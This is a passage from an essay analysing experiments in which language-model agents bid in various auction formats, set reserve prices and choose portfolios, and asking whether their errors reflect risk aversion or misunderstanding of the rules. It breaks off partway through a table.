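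Shah and colleagues reran the sealed-bid auctions as single rounds, with an instruction to maximize expected profit, and bids above value almost disappeared. The 2026 revision made single auctions the main design, lowered the top value to $49, and covered seven formats, including first-price, second-price, ascending-clock and common-value auctions.

The revision measures errors by scaled deviation. If b is a bid and b* the benchmark for the same value, the scaled deviation is

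100 · Σ|b − b*| / Σb*.

The scaled deviation measures the size of the errors but not their direction, so it needs to be read alongside the shares of overbids and underbids. The same dollar error also gives a larger scaled deviation in a first-price auction than in a second-price one, because the benchmark bid is lower. With three bidders and values averaging $24.50, the average benchmark bid is $16.33 in a first-price auction and $24.50 in a second-price one, so an average error of $2 is a scaled deviation of 12% in the first and 8% in the second.

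The next table compares the 2025 bids with the agent's value v. The last column, which is the author's own calculation, counts the bids that are a mistake in a single auction for anyone who prefers more money to less, regardless of their attitude to risk.

| Format | Risk-neutral benchmark | Below value | At value | Above value | Mistakes at any risk attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 2v/3 | 82.2% | 13.3% | 4.4% | 17.8% |
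| Second-price | v | 65.8% | 21.8% | 12.4% | 78.2% |
| Third-price | 2v | 42.2% | 30.7% | 27.1% | 42.2% |
| All-pay | 2v³/(3 · 99²) | 94.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 5.3% |

Some of these mistakes may have been deliberate experiments, since the agents were told to explore. Some were also tiny. A second-price bid $1 below value counts as a mistake but rarely lowers the bidder's profit.

### First-price auctions

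In the 2026 first-price auctions, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, all released in 2024, overbid. GPT-5-mini, released in August 2025, came within 0.1% of the benchmark, which is about as close as the rules allowed. Bids were limited to 10-cent steps, and rounding two-thirds of a whole-dollar value to the nearest step produces a scaled deviation of about 0.1%.

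Claude 3.5 Haiku had a scaled deviation of 24.1%, nearly all of it from overbids. How much risk aversion would that take? The following estimate is the author's own calculation, not a result of the study. If every bid was 24.1% above the benchmark of two-thirds of value, the model bid about 0.827 of its value. With three bidders, the formula r = n − (n−1)v/b then gives

r = 3 − 2/0.827 ≈ 0.58.

A player with this r is so cautious that she would accept about $1.90 in place of a coin toss for $10 or nothing. With a value of $30 and two risk-neutral rivals, she would bid $24.82 instead of $20 and give up about 20% of her expected profit. If all three bidders behaved this way, each would earn a little over half of what risk-neutral bidders earn, and the seller's revenue would be 24% higher.

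Much less risk aversion, or none, may be enough to explain the 2025 overbidding. About 18% of the first-price bids in that version were at or above the agent's value. Even an extremely cautious bidder should never bid that high, because such a bid cannot earn a profit. Shah and colleagues judged overbidding from a smoothed curve through all the bids, which a minority of very high bids can raise. If the other 82% of bids had been exactly at the benchmark and the 18% exactly at value, the average bid would have been 0.73 of value. Fitting the standard formula to that average would give an r of 0.24 for a group that contained no risk-averse bidders.

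A real risk preference should also stay the same when the prompt is translated. Shah and colleagues repeated the 2025 auctions with prompts in Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Hindi. Agents prompted in Russian bid close to their full value in first-price auctions, while results in the other three languages were much the same as in English.

A model that bids before finishing its arithmetic can look cautious. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* tested six small open-weight models on menus that state each bid's chance of winning. When the models had to answer after exactly 768 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), their wrong answers tended toward the highest bid on the menu. That bid is the most likely to win, so an economist who saw only the choices might infer risk aversion. The menus listed the bids in random order, and the models favored high bids wherever they appeared. On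 menus built from eBay closing prices, wrong answers reduced profit by 7–17% compared with exact calculation.

Most of this loss disappeared when the models had enough tokens to finish calculating, which risk aversion probably would not have done. Five of the six also ran with a limit of 4,096 tokens and the option to stop earlier, and they recovered 91–100% of the gap between answering with no reasoning and calculating exactly. In one case, Qwen3-4B had already worked out that one option was best when the shorter limit cut it off partway through the list, and it answered with the highest bid. With more tokens, it completed the list and chose correctly.

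### Second-price auctions

In the 2026 second-price auctions, where caution should not affect bids, most of the models that deviated from the benchmark bid below it. The 2025 agents also mostly underbid, with 66% of bids below value. People make mistakes about as often in this format, but they usually overbid. In Kagel and Levin's smaller groups, most bids were above value and 27% were at value, close to the agents' 22%.

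The squared errors that Shah and colleagues report for 2025 imply that the agents' bids were typically off by nearly $20, on values averaging about $50. Underbids account for 92% of the squared error.

The 2025 version suggested that the underbids show loss aversion, which means disliking losses more than one likes equal gains. This doesn't explain underbidding by an agent that understands the rule, because bidding one's value never loses money, so there are no losses to avoid by bidding less. A loss-averse agent might underbid if it wrongly believed it would have to pay its own bid, but then the problem would be that it misunderstood the auction.

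Unlike most models in 2026, which underbid, Claude 3.5 Haiku overbid in second-price auctions as well as first-price ones. This undermines the estimate of r = 0.58 from its first-price bids. No value of r leads to a second-price bid above value, so something other than risk aversion, such as confusion, must be raising those bids, and it could be raising the first-price bids too. If it added 5% to bids in both formats, removing that 5% would lower the first-price r from 0.58 to 0.46. If it added 10%, r would fall to 0.34. These corrections are only illustrative, since the effect may differ between the two payment rules.

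The direction of the error also depends on the experiment. Zhu and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku in second-price auctions with the same number of bidders and range of values but a differently worded prompt. Its bids averaged $0.50 below value, but the average absolute error was about $2, so it erred in both directions. If the errors came from a risk attitude of the model itself, rewording the rules would not turn overbids into underbids.

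### Third-price and all-pay auctions

At first sight the third-price results support the risk-aversion reading, because the 2025 bids in this format were low.

But risk aversion can lower third-price bids only toward the bidder's value, not below it. With three bidders, the risk-neutral benchmark is twice that value. Suppose a bidder with a value of $40 considers bidding $30. Bidding $40 instead changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is between $30 and $40. She then wins and pays the third-highest bid, which is no higher than that rival's bid, so she gains. Bidding below value is therefore a mistake whatever the bidder's attitude to risk, and 42% of the 2025 bids were below value.

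A limit in the prompt could explain many of the other low bids. Bids had to be between $0 and $99, the same range as values, but the benchmark bid was twice the agent's value. An agent with a value above $49.50 therefore could not submit the benchmark bid even if it had worked out the equilibrium. With a value of $70, for example, it would have had to bid $140. The limit cannot explain all of the low bids, though. In the single-round rerun, no agent bid above its value in the third-price auction, even though one with a value of $20 could have submitted the benchmark bid of $40.

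The all-pay results also suggest that the agents responded too little to the payment rule. At a value of $50, the benchmark bid is $33 in a first-price auction and $8.50 in an all-pay auction. In 2025, all-pay bids had the lowest average of the four formats. Still, using a chi-square test, Shah and colleagues found a significant difference between every pair of formats except all-pay and first-price (p = 0.26).

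One simple habit could produce most of these results. Zhu and colleagues also have GPT-4o bids from first-price, second-price and third-price auctions, and the model bid between 0.82 and 0.88 of its value on average under all three rules. Consider an agent that always bids 0.85 of its value:

| Format, three bidders | Benchmark as a share of value | The agent's error | r that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
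| First-price | 0.67 | 28% too high | 0.65 |
| Second-price | 1.00 | 15% too low | none |
| Third-price | 2.00 | 58% too low | none |

This agent's explanations fit habit better than risk aversion. In the second-price auctions, its most common plan was to bid a little under value to keep a profit margin, which is sound advice for a first-price auction. An experimenter who ran only the first-price auction would conclude that the agent was very risk-averse.

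Varying the number of bidders can also help distinguish a fixed bidding habit from a risk preference. An agent that always bids 0.80 of its value appears to have an r of 0.50 with three bidders, 0.25 with four and zero with five, because the benchmark rises from 0.67 to 0.75 to 0.80. If the agent's bids reflected a stable risk preference, r would be the same at each group size. Shah and colleagues ran first-price auctions with four and five agents in 2025, and the smoothed bids were at or above the benchmark in both. They did not fit an r to each group size, so this test has yet to be done.

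The agents partly adjusted their bids to the auction rules. In the 2025 experiments, they bid more in second-price auctions than in first-price auctions, but the gap was smaller than theory predicts. It nearly closed when Shah and colleagues removed the planning and reflection steps and asked only for a number. In simulated eBay auctions with ten bidding periods, the eventual winner usually placed its final bid just before the close (sniping). When a late winning bid extended the auction, winners mostly bid earlier.

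### Sealed bids and ascending clocks

Risk aversion should not affect bids in an ascending clock auction either, since the best strategy is the same as in a sealed second-price auction. If agents bid badly in the sealed auction but well in the clock auction, it is probably because the sealed format is harder to understand.

In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li formalized the difference between clock and sealed-bid auctions with the concept of obvious strategy-proofness. A strategy is obviously best if, at any point where a player might abandon it, the worst result of continuing is at least as good as the best result of abandoning it. Suppose a bidder values an item at $26 and the clock stands at $21. Leaving earns her nothing, while staying until $26 earns her either nothing or a profit, so staying is obviously right. With a sealed bid, the worst result of bidding $26 is earning nothing, while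 the best result of bidding $21 is winning at a price near zero and earning almost $26. To see that $26 is the better bid, she has to compare the two bids for each possible set of rival bids.

In the 2025 version, Shah and colleagues followed Li's human experiments in using correlated values. Each agent's value was the sum of a shared amount and a personal amount, each between $0 and $20. Each agent still had exact information about its own value, so bidding that value remained a dominant strategy.

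| | Sealed second-price | Open clock | Closed clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap from value | $6.26 | $2.03 | $1.63 |
| Bids or exits at value | 18.7% | 70.0% | 76.7% |

Li's human subjects had average gaps similar to the agents', $6.52 with sealed bids and $2.48 on the clock. People in a later experiment did slightly better when they could see rivals leave. For the agents, the difference between the open and closed clocks was not significant, so their improvement on the clock did not depend on learning about rivals.

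The percentages in the second row somewhat overstate the improvement. Shah and colleagues counted a clock exit as correct if it was within one price step of the agent's value, while a sealed bid had to match the value exactly. They also had to leave out clock winners, because the auction ends before a winner reveals how long it would have stayed. An agent willing to stay past its value will often win, so many would-be overbids are missing from the clock data. Early exits are not lost in the same way, so the reduction in underbidding is more convincing than the reduction in overbidding.

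Zhu and colleagues found the same improvement with four models in single closed-clock auctions with independent values. One of the models was Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model that Google released in 2025.

| Model | Average gap from value, sealed | Average gap from value, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
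| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

Gemma appeared the most cautious of the four models in the sealed-bid auction, but in the clock auction its bids almost exactly matched the risk-neutral benchmark. Gemini's bids improved little in the clock auction, so the clock format does not correct every model's bidding.

The 2026 revision emphasizes rankings like this one when it compares models with people. Formats that are hard for people also tend to be hard for models, though the two often err in opposite directions.

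### Common values and the winner's curse

In the 2025 common-value auctions, the item was worth between $20 and $79. Each agent saw the item's value plus its own random error of up to $20 in either direction, and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. The highest estimate tends to be too high, a problem known as the winner's curse, and the average excess grows with the number of bidders, from $10 with three to about $14 with six.

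The table shows what this costs if everyone bids their estimate. For estimates not near either end of the range, it also shows how far below her estimate a risk-neutral bidder should bid in equilibrium.

| Bidders | Winner's average profit if all bid their estimates | Equilibrium reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6.67 | $0 |
| 3 | $0 | $6.67 |
| 4 | −$4.00 | $10.00 |
| 5 | −$6.67 | $12.00 |
| 6 | −$8.57 | $13.33 |

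The reduction is based on the item's average value when a bidder's own estimate ties with the highest rival estimate, since that is when a slightly higher or lower bid decides who wins. The 2025 version states the rule slightly differently and assumes that the bidder has the highest estimate, which would give a reduction of $10 with three bidders. The difference does not affect its results because the agents were judged by the winners' profits.

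Shah and colleagues found that the agents did not adjust their bids to allow for the winner's curse. The median winner's profit fell as the number of bidders rose from two to six, and it was negative more often in the larger auctions. This matches the table's prediction for bidders who trust their estimates. Human subjects similarly have little trouble in groups of three or four but suffer serious losses in groups of six or seven.

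These bids are also evidence against risk aversion. A bidder with constant absolute risk aversion of A = 0.1 per dollar would bid about $6 below her estimate even if she were unaware of the winner's curse, because the item's value is uncertain. The GPT-4 agents made no such reduction, although their high bids in first-price auctions had suggested caution.

GPT-5-mini also had trouble with common-value auctions in the 2026 revision, where its scaled deviations were 30.2% and 14.8%, after almost none in the first-price auction with private values. For comparison, a bidder in the 2025 three-bidder design who had an estimate of $50 and ignored the winner's curse would bid about 15% too much. The model may have done better with private values because the answer, two-thirds of value with three bidders, is a standard textbook result it can recall, whereas a common-value bid requires working out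 what winning would reveal about the item's value.

Part of the 30.2% and 14.8% might not be error. In a common-value auction, the best bid depends on how rivals bid, so the benchmark is the best reply only to rivals who also follow it. An agent that expected its rivals to ignore the winner's curse could have good reason to depart from the benchmark.

Experiments with people give further reason to see the winner's curse as a failure of reasoning rather than an attitude to risk. In a game tested by Holt and Sherman in 1994, a buyer makes one offer for a company that is worth 50% more to her than to its owner. The owner knows the company's worth and accepts any offer that covers it, so acceptance suggests a lower value. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares the best offer with that of a buyer who ignores this inference. With one range of company values, she offers 3.56 when 3.00 is best.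 With another, she offers 0.81 when 1.00 is best. Human subjects erred in the predicted direction both times, by more than predicted. A single attitude to risk would not easily explain why the same people offered too much in one case and too little in the other.

In a related 2009 experiment by Charness and Levin, subjects still overbid when they had no opponent. The overbidding largely disappeared when the experimenters presented a simple version of the problem as an explicit choice between lotteries. The money and the chances were the same, but subjects no longer had to work out what an accepted offer implied. Running both versions with language-model agents would be an easy way to separate the two explanations for those agents too.

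### What newer models get wrong

Newer models mostly bid close to the benchmark in standard private-value auctions. Besides GPT-5 mini's first-price result, Zhu and colleagues found that a more capable panel (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) played close to the dominant strategy in second-price auctions. Better prompts therefore had little error to remove. The large deviations of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash are weak evidence of how a current model would bid in the same auction.

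Newer models still bid poorly when the prompt does not tell them what winning is worth. *MarketBench* (2026) tested whether models can estimate their own chance of completing a task well enough to bid profitably for it. It simulated an auction over 93 tasks, with a reserve price that a bid had to meet to win.

| Model | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit per task with full information |
|---|---|---|---|
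| GPT-5.2 | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |

GPT-5.2 won so rarely that it captured less than 2% of the available profit. A Gemini model in the same test bid aggressively, won 84.6% of its auctions and earned the most, even though it, like GPT-5.2, estimated its own success poorly. *MarketBench* attributes the distorted results to these poor estimates.

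Wrong beliefs of this kind are easy to mistake for risk attitudes. Suppose a task pays $1 on success and an agent has an 80% chance of completing it. A risk-neutral agent that believes its chance is 40% would value the task at 40 cents. So would a risk-averse agent that knows the true chance and has an r of 0.76. Their bids would be identical, so an experimenter could tell them apart only by asking each for its estimated chance of success or by giving both the true figure.

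## Auctions with changed instructions, and the reasons agents give

Rewording a prompt without changing the values, the payment rule or the number of bidders can help distinguish a preference from an error. Suppose an agent bids $25 for an item worth $30 to it in a second-price auction. A clearer explanation that adds no new facts should raise the bid if the agent misread the payment rule, but not if it has a settled preference for bidding low. Telling an agent that understands the auction to be cautious or bold should not change its bid either, because $30 is the best bid whatever its attitude to risk.

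The method is imperfect because a prompt can also change a bid by hinting at the answer or setting a tone. The most informative prompts help an agent work out the consequences of a bid without recommending what to bid.

### Assigned risk attitudes

Zhu and colleagues tested twenty wording changes with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B in single second-price auctions with three bidders and values up to $49. With the standard prompt, bids averaged $2.67 below value.

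Three of the changed instructions gave the agent one of the coin-toss risk attitudes described earlier. Bids fell to an average of $4.71 below value under the risk-averse persona (toss valued at $4) and averaged $1.82 below value under the risk-neutral one ($5). The risk-seeking persona ($6) led Claude 3.5 Haiku to bid $8.40 above value and affected the other models less.

An agent that understood the auction would have bid its value under all three personas. The shifts therefore show that these models respond strongly to words about risk, but not that they worked out what a risk attitude implies for this auction.

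Mistaking the auction for a first-price one would not explain the risk-averse result either. In a first-price auction with three bidders, someone who values the coin toss at $4 should bid about 0.73 of value instead of the risk-neutral 0.67, which would raise the average bid by $1.44. The agents with the risk-averse persona lowered their bids by $2.04. They seem to have taken caution in its everyday sense of spending less, but theory does not predict that risk aversion lowers bids in either auction.

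The risk-seeking persona may have made three of the four models more accurate. The average absolute error across all four was $3.49, close to the $3.20 without a persona. If each model supplied the same number of bids, Claude accounts for at least $2.10 of the $3.49, and the other three had an average error of at most $1.85, about half their usual $3.59. Those three had been bidding too low, so raising their bids would have brought them closer to value. Claude's bids had been close to value on average, and with the persona they rose far above it.

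The standard bids fall between the risk-averse and risk-neutral results, but this does not show that the models are mildly risk-averse by default. Risk attitude should not affect these bids at all, so they cannot be used to measure it. The risk-neutral persona also removed only a third of the average underbid, and its effect on absolute error was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It would be more useful to test the same personas in a first-price auction, where the risk-averse one should bid higher.

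Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in a school-matching task. Each agent played a student ranking four schools, under a procedure that makes an honest ranking the best choice whatever the other students do. With the standard prompt, agents put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. The risk-averse persona raised this to about 18.8%, and the other two personas also increased it. The risk-neutral persona therefore slightly improved choices in the auction but worsened them in the matching task, although it gave agents no reason to choose differently in either.

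Shah and colleagues had used the same $5 persona in their 2025 second-price auctions and got a different result. The persona almost eliminated bids above value but did not reduce underbidding. The sum of squared errors from overbids fell from 7,213 to 59, while the sum from underbids rose from 78,652 to 89,920.

The difference in protocol probably explains much of this. The 2025 prompt encouraged risky exploratory bids, and the persona of a level-headed person may have counteracted that advice. Rerunning the auction with a single round had much the same effect on overbids, without any mention of risk. Agents in the single auctions of 2026 had no reason to experiment, so there were fewer such bids for the persona to prevent.

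### Gains, losses and endowments

Other prompts changed the description of the money without addressing the agent's attitude. The gain frame presented every outcome as a gain from zero and losing money as impossible, which is true only for bids up to the agent's value. The loss frame gave the agent an initial sum equal to the highest possible value and described outcomes as losses from that sum. The endowment frame also gave the agent an initial sum and described the payment as a deduction from it. A fourth prompt had the agent compare the prices at which it would sell and buy.

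| Added text | Average gap from value | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$2.67 | $3.13 |
| Gain frame | −$2.51 | $3.06 |
| Loss frame | −$3.44 | $3.73 |
| Endowment frame | −$3.40 | $4.00 |
| Selling and buying prices | −$2.17 | $2.46 |

The two columns use slightly different sets of standard auctions for comparison. None of the changes in absolute error was significant after adjusting p-values for the number of tests, although the endowment frame came closest (adjusted p-value, q = 0.10). Zhu and colleagues note that the extra underbidding under the loss and endowment frames conflicts with a simple account of loss aversion, which the 2025 paper had suggested as the explanation for low second-price bids.

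The endowment result is poor evidence against quasilinearity, even though a quasilinear bidder should ignore how much cash she holds. These auctions induce values by stating that the prize is worth v dollars. A bidder with wealth m who wins at price p ends with m + v − p dollars, and if she loses she keeps m. She therefore prefers winning whenever p is below v, whatever her wealth and however curved her utility of money. Wealth can lower her best bid only if she cannot afford to pay her value.

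The bids also moved in the opposite direction from an ordinary wealth effect. The buyer with square-root utility of money in the earlier example would pay more for an item as she became richer, but the agents bid less when the prompt gave them cash. Zhu and colleagues changed the description of the payment when they added the cash, so the wording alone could have lowered the bids. A proper test would keep the wording fixed, vary the endowment from, say, $50 to $500, and offer an item whose value to the agent is not just a sum of money.

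### Explaining the payment rule

If misunderstanding causes the low bids, explaining the rule should raise them. The payoff-tree prompt described two paths, one where the agent bids highest, wins and pays the second-highest bid, and one where it loses and pays nothing. The prompt also explained that the agent's bid determines the path but not the payment.

This reduced the average underbid from $2.67 to $1.13 and the average absolute error by 60%, from $3.20 to $1.29. GPT-4o's average bid rose from $3.28 below value to $0.86 below, and Gemma's from $5.27 below to $2.34 below. Claude 3.5 Haiku's average bid barely changed, but its absolute error fell from $2.02 to $1.11, because it had been bidding too high in some cases and too low in others, which the average concealed.

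A shorter prompt, which stated only that the bid determines whether the agent wins and not what it pays, reduced the average absolute error to $1.95. Both prompts helped all four models, but the statistical evidence is moderate. Each effect was significant as one of four planned comparisons (p ≈ 0.02), but not after correction for all twenty comparisons (q = 0.068).

These improvements favor the error explanation, because the changed instructions did not tell agents to feel differently about risk and gave them no new facts about their payoffs, since the standard prompt already stated that the winner pays the second-highest bid. Still, "your bid does not affect what you pay" comes close to recommending that agents bid their true value, so part of the improvement could come from following a hint.

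Prompts that only asked for more thought did less well. One told agents to consider the worst outcome of each possible bid, and their average error hardly changed ($3.24 before, $3.07 after). Another asked them what they expected the other bidders to do, and the error rose from $3.16 to $3.93. Rivals' likely bids don't affect the best bid in this auction, but the question may have encouraged agents to think they do.

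The 2025 experiments by Shah and colleagues separate reasoning help from advice more clearly. The table shows squared errors separately for overbids and underbids.

| Change to the second-price prompt | Squared error, overbids | Squared error, underbids |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,213 | 78,652 |
| Describe an ascending clock | 177 | 85,488 |
| Ask what happens after a higher or lower bid | 1,160 | 24,591 |
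| Advise bidding one's value | 2,665 | 5,521 |
| Advise bidding half one's value | 169 | 141,137 |

Direct advice worked best. The prompt told the agent that economists had found bidding one's value to be the dominant strategy, and asked it to consider whether the economists might be right. Most of the remaining errors came from agents that tried small departures from this advice.

But many agents also followed the false advice to bid half their value. Some raised their bids in later rounds but never reached the right strategy. The success of the correct advice therefore shows mainly that the agents follow advice, since it would have raised an agent's bids whether the agent was confused or obedient.

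The prompt about higher and lower bids is stronger evidence of error. It instructed the agent to consider a bid, imagine the others' bids, and work out what would happen if it bid more or less. The prompt gave neither the answer nor any information about the payment rule, yet it cut the total squared error by 70%. An agent that bid low out of risk aversion would have had no reason to change its bid after that exercise.

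Describing the sealed auction as an ascending clock auction improved bidding less reliably. The agent's sealed bid served as the price at which it would automatically leave a simulated clock auction. In 2025, this description nearly eliminated overbids but made underbids slightly worse. In the 2026 revision, Shah and colleagues report that it improved bidding for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku but not for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Zhu and colleagues found that their clock wording improved Gemma's bidding and worsened Gemini's, with no significant effect overall.

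An actual clock auction helped all four of their models, probably because it never asks the agent to choose one number in advance.

### The reasons in 21,990 plans

Agents in these experiments write a short plan before they bid, which might show why they make errors. Zhu and colleagues collected 21,990 plans from the four models, including 14,073 from sealed second-price auctions. They used a program to search each plan for 18 kinds of wording, such as mentions of a profit margin or worries about overpaying, and to classify the plan by type of strategy.

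The first-price reasoning noted earlier in GPT-4o's second-price plans was the most common kind of reasoning across the four models. For example, when GPT-4o's value for an item was $34, it planned to "bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win" and bid $33.90. Bidding ten cents below its value could not increase its profit from winning and could only make it lose the item.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a value of $44, also bid ten cents less, "to avoid overbidding and risking a loss". A bid of $44 carried no risk of a loss, so this reason reflects a false belief about the auction, even though it sounds like risk aversion. Changing the agent's attitude to risk would not correct that belief.

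GPT-4o's plans hardly changed with the payment rule. It stated an intention to bid below value in 66% of first-price plans, 68% of second-price plans and 60% of third-price plans. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes misnamed the auction, calling it "first-price" in 19% of its plans under the standard second-price prompt.

Words about caution poorly predict how low a model bids. The next table shows how often these words appeared under the standard prompt.

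| Model | Worry about overpaying | Describe the bid as cautious | Use risk vocabulary | Average gap from value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 59% | 6% | 52% | −$0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 15% | 7% | −$1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 13% | 33% | −$3.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89% | 86% | 23% | −$5.30 |

Claude used risk vocabulary most often but underbid least. Gemma's behavior was more consistent with caution, since it usually called its bids cautious and bid lowest. But caution cannot explain why most of Gemma's underbidding disappeared in the clock auction.

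When a plan named a dollar amount, that amount closely predicted the actual bid, with a correlation between 0.97 and 0.99 in each model. The error was therefore usually present before the agent gave its final bid. By contrast, the small reasoning models that chose from menus of bids often lost money even after the best option's value had appeared in their text.

A plan can predict a bid without explaining why the agent chose it. An agent that has written "bid $33.90" will probably bid $33.90 even if the profit margin it mentioned was not the reason it chose that number. Zhu and colleagues cite 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues showing that a model's explanation may not reflect the computation behind its answer.

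Their own experiments give further reason for doubt. The short prompt about winning and paying reduced bidding errors, but none of the 600 plans written under it repeated the point that had apparently helped, and the share that correctly described the payment rule fell from 3.9% to 2.8%. Under the worst-case prompt, the share of plans that discussed worst cases rose from 2% to 43%, but bids did not clearly improve. Under the risk-averse persona, the share that used risk vocabulary rose from 29% to 99%, but some of that vocabulary was repeated from the prompt.

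The measurement is also rough. The prompt limited plans to 50 words, too few to record the reasoning fully. Keyword searches miss paraphrases and can misclassify a plan that mentions a strategy only to reject it. When a second model classified a sample of 2,573 plans, it agreed only moderately with the program on broad categories (kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A misunderstanding of the payment rule could still explain the low bids, but the better evidence for it comes from how bids change when the rule is easier to follow.

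### Stronger models and another kind of error

Under the standard prompt, the more capable models in Zhu and colleagues' study bid almost exactly their value, with an average absolute error of $0.03.

The newer models' 5,985 plans also differed from the older group's. In sealed-bid auctions, many of them relied mainly on a formal argument that bidding one's value is a dominant strategy. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this least often, in 12% of its plans, compared with 36% for GPT-5 mini, 43% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 55% for GPT-5. No model in the older group exceeded about 1%.

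A change of wording could still cause large errors. One prompt described the highest rival bid as the agent's "price to win", which it would pay if its own bid was higher. This accurately describes a second-price auction without using the words "second-highest bid". Claude Sonnet 5, which had bid exactly its value, now missed it by $8.70 on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini continued to bid correctly.

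Most of Claude Sonnet 5's error came from plans that derived the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction, which is two-thirds of value with three bidders. Zhu and colleagues found 145 such plans, with bids averaging $8.81 below value. An economist who saw only the bids might call the model extremely cautious, when it had calculated a risk-neutral bidder's bid for the wrong auction. The plans are helpful here because they contain a formula that matches the size of the error.

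### Sellers who set a reserve price

The bidding experiments do not show whether agents are also cautious when they sell. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had agents act as the seller in 60 second-price auctions. Before each auction, the agent learned how many automated bidders it faced (1, 4, 7 or 10) and set a reserve price between 0 and 100, below which it would not sell. The seller received the second-highest bid if two or more bids met the reserve, and the reserve price if only one did.

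Feng and colleagues ran 40 agents on each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using versions dated from October 2024 to February 2025. Each agent had the demographic profile of a participant in an earlier experiment with people.

The instructions showed the agents a sample of bidders' values averaging 25. These came from a distribution in which the chance that a value is below R is F(R) = (R/100)^(1/3). The item costs the seller nothing, so a risk-neutral seller should raise the reserve until the gain from a higher price balances the loss from missed sales:

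1 − F(R) = R · F′(R).

Since R · F′(R) is one-third of F(R) here, the condition gives F(R) = 3/4 and a reserve of about 42. A risk-averse seller should set a lower one. With the utility function x^(1−r) for each auction's profit, her best reserve is

R = 100 · [3(1−r) / (4−3r)]³,

which is 21.6 when r = 0.5. The number of bidders appears in neither formula. A slightly higher reserve matters only when every bidder except one falls below it, and the choice in that event is the same however many bidders there are.

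| Seller | Default reserve | Told to be risk-averse | Told to be risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 20.7 | 81.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 20.5 | 41.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 30.8 | 63.3 |
| People | 27.3 | – | – |

People and models both set average reserves well below 42. People's reserves varied much more, with a standard deviation of 23, compared with 8 to 12 for the models. The low reserves did not put the models at a disadvantage, because competition among bidders usually determines the price. By default, the models earned between 33.0 and 34.5 per auction, against 32.8 for people.

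In the first version of their paper, Feng and colleagues observed that the default reserves closely matched those under the risk-averse instruction, and inferred that the models are conservative by default. The averages in the published version support this match only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose reserve averaged 23.4 by default and 20.5 under the risk-averse instruction. The same instruction raised GPT-4o's average by 4.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 12.6. A cautious seller should lower the reserve to make a sale more likely, but these two models may have treated a high reserve as protection against selling too cheaply.

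Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a lower average reserve under the risk-averse instruction than by default, yet its reported share of items sold fell from 77% to 57%. With the stated distribution of bidders' values, a constant reserve of 20.5 should sell about 81% of the time. The bidders' values may have differed between the conditions, so the reserves are safer to compare than the sales or profits.

Risk aversion also fails to explain how the default reserves varied with the number of bidders, because a stable preference would give the same r in each case. GPT-4o set an average reserve of about 2 with one bidder, and all three models settled between 20 and 26 with four or more. A reserve of 2 implies an r of about 0.88, and a seller with that r would accept 4 cents instead of a coin toss for $10 or nothing. Reserves of 20 to 26 imply an r between about 0.4 and 0.5.

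GPT-4o's low reserve was also costly in auctions with a single bidder, where the reserve matters most. A lone bidder pays the reserve price, so a reserve of 2 earns about 1.5 on average, compared with 10.5 at the best reserve. With several bidders, a low reserve does little harm because rival bids push up the price. GPT-4o may have applied that reasoning to auctions with no rival bidders. People, by contrast, kept raising their reserves as bidders were added, to nearly 40 with ten bidders.

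A second task in the same study gives more reason to doubt that the agents are generally cautious. They ordered stock before knowing how much customers would buy. If an item costs $4 and sells for $10, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, a risk-neutral seller orders about 180 units. A risk-averse seller orders fewer, to limit the loss from unsold stock. By default, the agents' orders clustered near the risk-neutral quantity, although their reserve prices had been far below the risk-neutral price.

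## Risk attitudes measured in lottery and portfolio choices

Researchers have also measured the risk attitudes of many models with simple choices between gambles, and most of the older models lean toward caution. No published study appears to have tested whether a model's lottery choices predict its bids, as they should if the attitude is real. There is reason to doubt they would, because the measured attitudes often change with the wording, the stakes and the stated goal.

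### Twelve models choosing portfolios

The most detailed estimates come from Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) between 10% and 55%. They asked each model for "the portfolio you prefer" and required it to answer A or B in a single token, so it could not reason first.

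They assumed that a return of x percentage points gives utility x − βx². If μ is a portfolio's expected return and σ its standard deviation, the average of x² is μ² + σ², so the portfolio's expected utility is

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²).

A risk-neutral model has β = 0, and a larger β means more risk aversion. β is a different measure from the coefficient r used for auctions. For open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read the scores the model gave to answers A and B, and estimated β from how the gap between the scores varied with return and risk. For closed models, they asked each question 20 times and fitted β to the share of A answers.

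All twelve models were risk-averse. The last two columns of the table show how well each model ignored irrelevant factors, where 1 means those factors had no effect.

| Model | β | Order of two identical portfolios | Adding a worse third portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
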